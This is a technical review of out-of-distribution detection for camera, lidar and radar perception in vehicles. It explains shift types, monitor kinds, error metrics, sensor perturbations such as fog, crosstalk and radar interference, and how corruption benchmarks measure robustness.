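# Choosing out-of-distribution detection methods for safety-critical perception systems

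## Why perception fails on unfamiliar inputs, and what a detector can catch

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, during operation, that an input differs from the data a neural network was trained on. Engineers call inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution. OOD detection became important as cars, trains, aircraft and robots began using neural networks to perceive their surroundings. A network produces an output for every input, and the output often looks the same whether or not training prepared the network for that input.

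A network trained to find pedestrians in clear-weather camera images may miss one standing thirty metres ahead in fog. It then returns an empty scene, exactly as it would on an empty road, so its output gives the car no reason to brake. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) start from a similar case in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* and call such results "silent failures".

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel, and gives distance only indirectly. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A radar uses radio waves to measure distance and the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. It works better in fog than the other two, but resolves shapes coarsely. The perception network turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class such as "pedestrian" and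 a confidence score. The system drops every entry that scores below a fixed threshold.

Fog interferes with the first step of this process by reducing contrast. In the usual physical model, an object at distance D keeps a fraction exp(−βD) of its contrast, where β measures the density of the fog. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, simulate fog with β as high as 0.12 per metre, at which a pedestrian thirty metres away keeps less than 3% of the original contrast. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that as contrast falls in images of drones, detections drop below the confidence threshold and are discarded. Recall, the share of real objects that the network finds, fell from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 in moderate fog.

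An alarm based on low confidence scores can miss perception failures. A network can be wrong with high confidence, and a missed object may leave no candidate detection, as *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar perception, points out. In either case, there is no low score to trigger the alarm. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes object detection as a pipeline of four steps, and a failure at any one of them can remove the object from the output.

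Fog can lower detection both because it is unfamiliar to the network and because it hides objects, and Chaar and Weidl's experiment allows a rough estimate of each effect. They trained five copies of one network on driving images, one for each condition from clear to very heavy fog, and tested every copy on every condition. The clear-weather copy found 36.3% of objects in clear images and 7.6% in the densest fog. The four copies trained on foggy images found between 22.5% and 25.4% in that same fog. More than half of the clear-weather copy's loss therefore came from its training, and training on fog did not repair the rest. The fog was synthetic, and the figures cover all classes of object, so the split for real pedestrians could differ. The loss can also be much smaller. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), a network trained on clear images had an average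 precision for pedestrians (a combined measure of missed and spurious detections) of 0.271 on clear images, and 0.238 and 0.225 on two sets of foggy ones.

The problem also occurs on public roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Tesla cars running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla had equipped the cars with software meant to detect when the camera view degrades. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to that software might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation, which concerns the failure to warn as much as the failure of perception, was still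 open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for performance data in fog, smoke and glare in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency still describes the defect as alleged.

### Covariate and semantic shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between an input x and its correct label y, p(y|x), stays the same. A network trained on daytime images faces a covariate shift when it runs at night, because pedestrians look different but their correct label is the same. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change, most often because something appears that belongs to none of the classes the network was trained to recognize.

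*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the network's training set has no class for dogs. It calls this a novelty and keeps "semantic shift" for known classes in unusual form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes when the training images were all from summer. Other authors call all of these semantic shift, which is more convenient here.

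Sensor perturbations are mostly covariate shifts. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, mountings that have worn loose and vibrate, and rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated. Ferreira and colleagues add pixel defects, random noise, snow and darkness. The distinction is useful because cleaning up the signal or switching to a backup sensor can help against a covariate shift, but an overturned truck is as unfamiliar in a sharp image as in a noisy one.

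The definition holds less well in extreme cases, though. If fog hides the pedestrian completely, nobody could recover the right label from the image, so p(y|x) has changed. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) raises the same doubt about whether a photograph of a dog should keep the label "dog" after it has been brightened until hardly anything is visible.

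### Three regions of input space, three kinds of monitor

A foggy frame can be a problem for several reasons, which call for different checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these reasons by defining three regions in the space of all possible inputs.

The operational design domain (ODD) contains the inputs that arise under the conditions the engineers specified for the system. For a landing aid, those conditions might be clear daylight, a runway with distinctive markings and an aircraft within a certain cone of approach. The training distribution contains inputs that resemble the training data. The model scope contains the inputs on which a given network is correct. Nobody can determine the model scope exactly, because that would require the true answer for every possible input. Two networks with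 the same training data will also have different scopes.

A traffic-sign example from Hodge and colleagues fits the scheme well. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the training data barely cover it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover properly, because of how its developers tuned the training. That sign is in-distribution but outside the model scope.

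Dario and colleagues assign a kind of monitor, that is, a run-time check, to each of these threats:

- An ODD monitor tests explicit rules, usually with the help of other sensors that report position, speed or weather. Because engineers wrote the rules, they can also verify and certify them. The monitor misses whatever the rules leave out: satellite positioning gives the same reading whether or not the camera is looking into fog.
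- An OOD monitor, in their strict sense, examines only the input, for instance by comparing the brightness of an image or the amount of edges in it with the range found in the training data. It can run before the network does, and it has no information about how well the network copes.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor reads the network's internal activations or its outputs and looks for signs of an error. The proper test of such a monitor is whether its alarms coincide with wrong outputs.

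By this standard, most published "OOD detectors" are out-of-model-scope monitors, because they work on activations or confidence scores. Dario and colleagues want to distinguish the two because unusual activations can result from either a strange input or the network misreading an ordinary one. Researchers have not adopted this distinction so far and call both "OOD detectors".

The regions also depend on engineers' decisions. If the specification excludes fog, a foggy frame violates the ODD, and a visibility sensor might be the right monitor for it. If the specification allows fog but the training images contain none, the same frame is an OOD input. If the network was trained on foggy images and still misses the pedestrian, that is an in-distribution error. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD because engineers collect data to represent the ODD. But when the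 team checked a public dataset for runway detection, only about 64% of the training images met their own specification.

### Being unfamiliar and being wrong

Guérin and colleagues argue that familiarity is a poor guide to safety, although most research on detectors assumes that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. Their first objection is that "familiar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, 0.552 and then 0.379. At 0.804, the network still classifies about four in five images correctly. Whether to count those images as OOD is a matter of choice, and that choice changes how well a detector scores.

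Even if the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs were settled, a network may handle an OOD input correctly, in which case an alarm would discard a good output. It may also fail on an ordinary input, which a detector of unfamiliarity would not flag. To measure the second effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from to reject every OOD image and accept every in-distribution one. They ran it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 OOD datasets with two network designs. A third of the datasets contained new classes, a third blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and a third images altered on purpose to fool the network.

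Even with new classes, where the network is always wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on the other two kinds because the network gets some of those inputs right, so its errors on familiar inputs are a larger share of the total. For example, the network gets 63 of 1,000 original photographs wrong, and 196 of 1,000 at the first level of brightening. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened photographs, so it catches 196 of the 259 errors, misses the other 63 (24%), and discards 804 correct answers. At the strongest brightening, the network gets 621 of the brightened photographs wrong, and the share of errors missed drops to 9%. OOD detection is therefore more useful against severe perturbations than mild ones.

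The 7% figure will not carry over to a car or a train, because it comes from classifying small images and depends on the proportion of ordinary to unfamiliar inputs and on how often the network fails on ordinary ones. The direction of the result still holds, since every network makes some errors on ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking changed when they counted caught errors instead of caught OOD inputs, so an engineer who relies on a published ranking on OOD data may choose the wrong method.

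Most existing detectors can still serve as error detectors without modification, but Guérin and colleagues ask for a different way of testing them. Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, add that the kind of threat still matters for testing, because a monitor that catches errors well under one perturbation may do badly under another.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

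A detector scores how abnormal each frame looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose an engineer has 100 normal and 100 foggy frames, each with one pedestrian, and sets the threshold so that 95 of the normal frames pass without an alarm. The following counts are illustrative.

| Frames | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, pedestrian found | 4 | 86 | 90 |
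| Normal, pedestrian missed | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Foggy, pedestrian found | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Foggy, pedestrian missed | 44 | 6 | 50 |

The miss rate is the share of cases needing an alarm that get none, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that get one. Both depend on which cases need an alarm. If the aim is to detect fog, the detector raises no alarm on 20 of the 100 foggy frames and a false alarm on 5 of the 100 normal frames, so the rates are 20% and 5%. If the aim is to detect perception errors, the same detector on the same frames raises no alarm on 15 of the 60 frames with a missed pedestrian and a false alarm on 40 of the 140 correct frames, so the rates are 25% and 29%.

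Dario and colleagues also count errors, but divide by the total number of frames. The safety gain is the share of frames where the detector catches an error, here 45 of 200, or 22.5%. The residual hazard is the share where it misses an error, 7.5%, and the availability cost is the share where it rejects a correct output, 20%. These three figures depend on the mix of frames. Half the frames in the table are foggy, a far larger share than most vehicles will encounter. If one frame in a hundred were foggy, and the network's error rate in each condition stayed the same, even a perfect fog detector would catch only about 5% of the errors, because nearly all of them would occur in normal frames.

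Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms, so researchers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. With 100 foggy OOD frames and 100 in-distribution frames, there are 10,000 pairs, and if the foggy frame has the higher score in 9,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. But a deployed system runs at one threshold, and we can infer little from the AUROC about performance at any particular threshold. For example, the operating point in the table is compatible with any AUROC between 0.76 and 0.99.

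FPR95 is closer to practice. It is usually the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, which in the table is 20%. Here "in-distribution" is the positive result, so an accepted foggy frame counts as a false positive. Some papers instead treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal frames rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues use "FPR" for their monitor's false alarm rate, fix it at 5%, and report how many of the people in the accepted images the network found. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the convention first. In specifications, Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to require a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, not merely "a robust OOD detector".

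Which numbers to require depends on which perturbations the system's sensors will meet, how much each one degrades this particular network's performance, and how dependable the function must be. Fog that leaves the output correct, for example, needs no alarm. Safety standards express the required dependability as a safety integrity level, which limits how many errors may pass unnoticed.

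## Types of perturbation in camera, lidar and radar

A perturbation can enter the signal in the air in front of the sensor, on the sensor's cover, inside the sensor, or in the software that processes its output. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the perturbations of all three sensors by cause, into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults and combinations of these. The cause determines which safety standard applies. A failed laser is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262, while fog that prevents a working lidar from detecting objects is a performance limit and falls under ISO 21448.

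A detector often cannot identify the cause of an anomaly from the data alone. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* that one symptom can have several sources. Fog on the road and condensation on the lens can both lower an image's contrast, so a low-contrast alarm is not enough to determine whether wiping the lens would help.

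### Camera

A pixel measures light by counting photons, and the count fluctuates by roughly its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight has noise of about 1%, and one that collects 100 at night has noise of about 10%. The electronics add some more noise. Low light therefore makes an image grainy as well as dark, and a camera that amplifies the signal to restore the brightness amplifies the grain too. This change takes tens of minutes at dusk but only about a second when a vehicle enters a tunnel.

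The camera can also lengthen the exposure, but this causes motion blur. If a car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a 20-millisecond exposure smears the scene across about 13 pixels on a camera with 32 pixels per degree. This blur ends with the turn, whereas blur from an out-of-focus lens lasts until someone repairs it.

Dead pixels appear suddenly and stay black or white at the same place in every frame, whereas random bright and dark specks (impulse noise) change place from frame to frame. Possenti and colleagues note that a lidar's laser can permanently destroy camera pixels. They also list faults that affect more of the image, such as parallel lines across it or wrong colours from a failed colour filter.

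Dirt on a camera lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch that stays in place while the scene moves. Mud builds up over a journey and remains until something removes it, but water can obscure the view much faster. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports tests in which a vehicle pulling in just ahead threw up spray that blocked the view immediately. An active cleaning system could not keep the view clear at close distances because new spray kept hitting the windscreen.

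Glare appears within a frame or two when the car turns towards a low sun, and disappears as quickly. The brightest pixels saturate and lose all detail, and light scattered inside the lens lowers the contrast elsewhere. Rain adds streaks to the image, and drops on the lens bend the light and distort whatever is behind them. The streaks last as long as the shower, but the drops may stay a little longer.

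Besides reducing contrast, fog adds light. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* uses the standard formula for the brightness I of a pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, and t the share of contrast that remains at distance d in fog of density β. Visibility is about 3/β, so β = 0.03 per metre means a visibility of 100 metres. In fog of that density with A = 0.8, t is 0.41 at thirty metres. At that distance, a dark coat (J = 0.1) in front of a pale wall (J = 0.5) brightens to 0.52 and the wall to 0.68, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16. A detector can therefore check for two signs of fog, weak contrast and a lack of dark pixels. Fog usually takes minutes or hours to form and clear, but a car at motorway speed can drive into a bank of it in a second or two.

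Compression is a perturbation that the system itself introduces. JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and discards fine detail within each, so strong compression leaves visible block edges and removes small, distant objects first. If the camera shares a data link, the compression may vary with the load on that link.

Benchmarks apply most of these effects to clean images by formula. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 kinds of perturbation in the literature and kept the 32 that still left a valid driving scene. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the picture, took the intensity just before that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal severity levels. Level 3 fog in such a benchmark has no fixed visibility in metres, and it may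 be more or less severe than level 3 blur. If a system's operational design domain permits fog with visibility down to 100 metres, an engineer has to work out which level that corresponds to.

### Lidar

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner et al., 2021) models an echo from an object at distance R as keeping a fraction exp(−2αR) of the power it would have in clear air, where α is the attenuation coefficient of the fog. The droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor (backscatter). If the backscatter is stronger than the echo from the object, the lidar reports a point in mid-air instead of on the object.

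In real fog, these false points are spread unevenly. Hahner and colleagues show a road with a hill on one side and open ground on the other. The hill returned strong echoes and its side of the point cloud had almost no false points, while false points filled a half circle around the car on the open side. Many lidars can record the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest. The last echoes contained fewer false points than the strongest, but still a significant number.

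Rain and snow consist of fewer, larger particles, so they tend to produce isolated false points where a drop or flake crosses a beam. They also wet the road, which can stay wet long after the rain has stopped. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark of lidar perturbations, includes wet ground as a separate condition because a film of water takes energy from the pulse, so the road returns weaker echoes or none. Spray sticks to the lidar's window as it does to a lens, although one lidar in the spray tests flung the droplets off because its whole housing rotates.

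Faults inside the lidar produce more regular patterns in the data. The laser diodes weaken with age, which gradually shortens the range, and a beam that fails leaves an empty row in the point cloud. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at thirty metres spans about 3.2 degrees, so a lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart hits that person with eight beams. If every second beam fails, only four remain. Wear in the scanning mechanism can narrow the field of view, and mud on the window can do the same by leaving an empty sector. Failing timing electronics drop whole frames.

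Crosstalk occurs when a lidar receives a pulse from another lidar and processes it as its own echo. It then uses the unrelated arrival time to compute a distance and reports a point where there is nothing. Such points appear and disappear while the other lidar is in view. Strong sunlight also adds false points by raising the background light in the receiver.

A misaligned lidar produces a normal point cloud in the wrong place. If vibration or heat turns its mounting by one degree, an object 60 metres away appears about a metre to the side, and its lidar bounding box no longer matches the one from the camera. A timing error has a similar effect. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds between the two sensors produces an offset of one metre. Misalignment can develop over months or follow a single knock against the kerb, and it lasts until recalibration.

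### Physical simulation and cheap approximation

Recording and labelling enough data in bad weather is expensive, so most tests of detectors use simulated perturbations. The simulations differ in how closely they follow the physics, and a detector can give different results on each.

Physically based methods simulate what happens to each lidar pulse. Hahner and colleagues compute the attenuated echo and the backscatter for every point. If the echo is stronger, the point keeps its position but loses intensity; otherwise, it moves closer to the sensor. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models individual snowflakes as opaque spheres, with sizes that depend on the snowfall rate, and computes which flakes each beam hits and how much of the beam they reflect. *Robo3D* adopts this method. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) calculates each flake's diameter by multiplying the diameter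 it would have as a melted drop by a factor between 1, for wet and compact snow, and 5, for dry and feathery snow. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) draws the scattering particles at random and covers rain, snow and several types of fog.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, needed something faster, because they wanted to perturb the live lidar signal of a moving car and the full physical models could not keep up. They decide the fate of each point by a weighted coin toss. A point at distance d survives with probability

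P(survive) = exp(−αd)

where α sets the severity. They then add false points near the sensor to imitate backscatter. The method handles more than five point clouds per second.

Suppose α is 0.01 or 0.03 per metre. In Hahner and colleagues' model, these values correspond to a visibility of 300 and 100 metres. The shares of points that survive are:

| | Object at 30 m | Object at 90 m |
|---|---|---|
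| α = 0.01 per metre | 74% | 41% |
| α = 0.03 per metre | 41% | 7% |

The share of points lost to fog depends only on the product of α and d, so tripling the distance has the same effect on it as tripling the density of the fog. Even in clear air, the number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian who returns 90 points at thirty metres returns about 10 at ninety. In the lighter fog, an average of 67 points survive at thirty metres and 4 at ninety. In the denser fog, the averages are 37 and fewer than one, so the nearer pedestrian is still easy to recognise but the farther one has practically vanished.

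The approximation deletes points at random, with the same probability for every surface at a given distance. A real lidar detects an echo only if enough power returns, so a white van may remain complete at a distance where a dark coat disappears. The physical model calculates how much power an echo keeps, while the approximation calculates the share of points to delete. At thirty metres in the denser fog, the physical model leaves an echo with 17% of its power, which may or may not be enough for detection, and the approximation deletes 59% of the points.

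This difference could mislead an engineer comparing detectors. Hahner and colleagues' algorithm dims or moves points but never deletes them, although a real lidar would also lose echoes too weak to register. A detector that counts points would therefore respond to fog simulated by randomly deleting points, but could miss the physically simulated fog entirely. A detector that uses intensities might do the reverse.

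There is some evidence that physically simulated fog is better for training perception networks. Hahner and colleagues trained five networks on their physical simulation and on fog from a simpler model, then tested them on recordings of real dense fog. All five did better with the physical simulation, by 0.4 to 2.2 points of mean average precision. This gain is modest, and it does not show whether out-of-distribution detectors also rank differently on the two kinds of fog.

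Simulated camera images have similar weaknesses. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* describes a method of filling in missing distances that placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave the sky clear while fog covered the street. Other simulators take the fog's colour from a clear sky, which gives the fog a blue tint. Real fog is almost neutral because its droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally. A detector tested on blue fog might score well by recognising the tint.

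### Radar

Rain weakens radar much less than lidar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives an attenuation of about 10 decibels per kilometre for a 77 GHz automotive radar in heavy rain, and about 35 for a common type of lidar in similar visibility. For an object 100 metres away, the signal travels 200 metres through the rain, which leaves about 63% of the radar signal's power and 20% of the lidar signal's. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), fog and dust in the air have little or no effect on radar.

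Radar does pick up rain, however. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey for railways, describes the same two effects as in lidar, attenuation and backscatter. In the measurements in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), raindrops produced a cluster of detections directly in front of the sensor, with far more detections in heavy rain than in light rain. The radar also registered the fewest points on a test vehicle when the rain was heavy.

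Interference from other radars has no close counterpart in a camera. Most automotive radars transmit chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily, and mix each echo with the outgoing chirp. The longer an echo takes to return, the further its frequency lags behind, and this constant difference gives the distance. Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, show what happens when the incoming signal is another radar's chirp. After mixing, its frequency at time t is

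f(t) = f₀ + (s₁ − s₂)·t

where s₁ and s₂ are the rates at which the two chirps rise and f₀ depends on their starting frequencies and timing. If the rates are equal, the frequency is constant and the signal looks exactly like an echo, so the radar reports a "ghost", an object that does not exist. If the rates differ, the frequency sweeps through the receiver's band in a brief burst. At a difference of 16 MHz per microsecond, it crosses a band of 25 MHz in 1.6 microseconds, less than a tenth of a typical chirp. Later processing spreads the burst over many distances and speeds, which raises the noise floor, the background level that an echo has to exceed.

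A raised noise floor hides weak reflectors first, and *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) lists pedestrians and cyclists among them. Longman and colleagues placed up to thirty radars around one under test in a shielded chamber. Five radars raised its noise floor by 2.5 decibels, fifteen by 5 and thirty by 8. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so an 8-decibel rise shortens the detection range by about 37%. Interferers affected another radar most when their chirps resembled its own. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) adds that signal processing in the receiver alone can rarely remove such interference.

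The same interference can affect a radar's object list differently depending on how the radar sets its detection threshold. Longman and colleagues tested one radar that reports every echo above a fixed threshold and one that adjusts its threshold to the local noise. The first produced many false detections, while the second produced none but lost some of its weaker real ones, so its output resembled that of a radar on an emptier road. An out-of-distribution detector that reads only this list would have little evidence of the interference. In the raw signal of a third radar, the interference was clearly visible as stripes across the affected chirps.

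Radar interference starts and stops as other vehicles move in and out of view. It does not necessarily increase with traffic, because vehicles also block each other's signals. In Longman and colleagues' simulated motorway, 33 of 143 vehicles had a clear line of sight to the radar at medium density, but only 23 of 334 did at high density.

Ghosts can also come from the radar's own signal. In multipath reflection, the wave bounces off several surfaces before it returns, and the longer path makes the object seem farther away. In *RadarSplat*, Kung, Harisha and colleagues (2025) find ghosts at regular intervals behind real objects in data from a rotating radar. For example, a strong reflector at 20 metres can produce ghosts at 40 and 60 metres. They also find receiver saturation, where a very strong echo overwhelms the receiver and raises the power by the same amount at every distance in that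 direction. The two effects often occur together and last as long as the reflector stays in the beam, perhaps a fraction of a second for a passing sign and much longer for a lorry ahead.

Blockage weakens every echo that passes through the dirty part of the cover. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) put water, dust and mud on a plastic plate and measured the one-way signal loss. Dry dust weakened the signal by at most 3 decibels, and a thick layer of water by more than 20. Since the signal crosses the cover twice, a one-way loss of 6 decibels halves the radar's range and a loss of 20 cuts it to a tenth. Mud that looked dry still held enough moisture to cause a loss of up to 3 decibels. The plate lay flat, and much of the water would run off an upright radar cover, so mud is the more realistic danger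 because it sticks.

Sources disagree about how ice affects radar. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* reports that an ice cover has no impact, while *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety*, which proposes a heater for radar covers, says even thin frost or ice causes considerable reflection and scattering. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that liquid water causes most of the degradation, so one possible explanation is that ice is fairly harmless until it starts to melt. Engineers should treat ice as a potential blockage until someone has measured its effect on the radar in question.

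There is less evidence on radar than on cameras or lidar. Possenti and colleagues compare nine earlier studies of sensor faults, and the only two that cover radar are literature surveys that provide no tool for producing the faults. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco test 41 perturbations for cameras and 31 for lidar, but none for radar. There is especially little research on ageing amplifiers, failed antenna elements and drift with temperature. Results may also not carry over from one radar product to another, because manufacturers use different antennas, signals and processing, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*.

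Some datasets are built on the assumption that radar is robust. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds simulated fog to the lidar data and leaves the radar data unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for fog, but testing on this dataset cannot reveal a weakness in the radar.

### Properties that bear on the choice of detector

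A detector can recognise a sudden perturbation, such as a failed beam or a splash of mud, by comparing each frame with those just before it. This method misses gradual changes, such as an ageing laser or slowly thickening fog, because the recent frames deteriorate along with the current one. Detecting gradual changes requires a fixed reference, such as statistics from the training data or from the day the sensor left the factory. A detector that averages over several seconds to avoid false alarms may also miss a short burst of interference.

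Comparing sensors with each other helps when a perturbation affects only one of them. Crosstalk disturbs only the lidar, so camera and radar data can reveal its false points. Fog and spray degrade both camera and lidar, and both may then wrongly show an empty road. Radar is the obvious sensor to check them against in these cases, but its coarse resolution makes it poor at detecting pedestrians. Different perturbations can also coincide, for example when fog obscures the camera's view while mud covers the radar. Possenti and colleagues know of no systematic catalogue of such combinations.

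Many perturbations change simple statistics of the raw signal, such as the contrast of an image, the number of points per lidar beam or the noise floor of a radar. Checks on these statistics take little compute and do not depend on the perception network. A misaligned lidar or a ghost target barely changes these statistics, because the data look normal even though they are wrong. The checks also require access to the raw signal. Two of the three radars that Longman and colleagues tested provided only finished detections, so an engineer who buys such a radar cannot check its raw signal.

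Deliberate attacks are a separate class because, unlike natural perturbations, they can be adapted to the detector. An attacker may choose a perturbation that leaves the monitored statistics unchanged and apply it at the worst moment. Miss rates measured on fog and dirt are therefore a poor guide to miss rates under attack. Zhao and colleagues assign attacks to cybersecurity, which has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and relies largely on controlling access to the vehicle's data and networks. Comparing independent sensors provides some further protection, because the attacker then has to produce consistent false readings in several of them.

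The table lists the most direct check for each perturbation. A monitor that reads the perception network's activations may respond to any perturbation that changes what the network computes.

| Perturbation | Sensor | Signature in the data | Kind of check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, low light | Camera | Grain, low brightness | Image statistics |
| Dead pixels, banding | Camera | Errors at the same place in every frame | Comparison over time |
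| Motion blur, defocus | Camera | Few sharp edges | Edge statistics |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | Camera | Soft or distorted patch that stays put while the scene moves | Comparison over time |
| Glare | Camera | Areas at maximum brightness | Image statistics |
| Falling rain | Camera | Streaks, reflections on the road | Image statistics, rain sensor |
| Fog | Camera | Contrast falling with distance, no dark pixels | Image statistics, visibility sensor |
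| Compression | Camera | Block edges, missing fine detail | Image statistics, data rate of the link |
| Fog, rain, snow | Lidar | Weak or missing distant points, false points in the air | Point and intensity statistics, comparison with radar |
| Lost beams, narrowed field of view | Lidar | Empty rows or sectors | Point count per beam and direction |
| Crosstalk | Lidar | Isolated points that soon vanish | Comparison over time and with other sensors |
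| Misalignment | Lidar, camera or radar | Normal data, constant offset from the other sensors | Comparison between sensors |
| Interference, different chirp rates | Radar | Stripes in the raw signal, raised noise floor | Raw signal statistics |
| Interference, equal chirp rates | Radar | Ghost resembling a real object | Comparison with other sensors |
| Multipath | Radar | Ghosts at regular intervals behind a strong reflector | Pattern along the beam, comparison with other sensors |
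| Receiver saturation | Radar | Equal rise in power at all distances in one direction | Raw signal statistics |
| Water, mud or melting ice on the cover | Radar | Weaker echoes, shorter range | Echo strength over time, comparison with other sensors |
| Deliberate attack | Any | Varies, possibly no unusual statistics | Comparison of independent sensors, security measures |

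## Measuring how much performance a perturbation costs

Once engineers know which perturbations a sensor will encounter, they must measure how much each one harms the perception network. The usual tool is a corruption benchmark, where "corruption" means a perturbation. Its makers take a public dataset of clean recordings in which people have labelled every object, and apply a synthetic perturbation at several severity levels. They then run a trained network on the clean recordings and each altered copy, and compare the scores. The original labels remain valid because the objects have not moved. Only the perturbation changes, which is hard to achieve with recordings of real weather.

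*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) extended this method from image classification to object detection, with 15 camera corruptions at five severities. It also forbids training on the benchmark's corruptions, because the score is meant to measure how a network copes with perturbations it has not seen. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues extended the method to networks that place boxes in three-dimensional space. They designed 27 corruptions of lidar and camera data, again at five severities, and applied them to three driving datasets to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Networks that fuse lidar and camera data were more robust than camera-only networks. Two other benchmarks from 2023 cover one type of sensor each. RoboBEV applies eight corruptions to a car's surround cameras, and *Robo3D* perturbs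 only lidar.

The rule against training on the test perturbations is easy to break. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *RoboFusion* that their network beat an earlier one by about 23 points on the weather corruptions of KITTI-C. But they had pre-trained its image encoder on pictures with the same benchmark's rain, snow, fog and sunlight, at all five severities. Simulated fog is therefore no longer an out-of-distribution input for that network, and the score is weak evidence of how it would perform in weather it was not trained on.

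### Robustness scores

Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, perturb camera and lidar data from nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. They define a network's resistance ability (RA) under corruption c at severity s as the share of its clean score that it keeps:

RA(c, s) = M(c, s) / M(clean)

M is usually the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mean average precision (mAP) with the accuracy of the boxes the network finds. Averaging over the three severities gives RA(c), and averaging RA(c) over all corruptions gives the mean resistance ability.

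Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, use the same quantity under the name resilience score (RS). If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the scores at the three severities, then

RS = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 · A(clean))

Both benchmarks also compare each network with a baseline network, whose scores are B₁, B₂ and B₃:

relative score = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃) − 1

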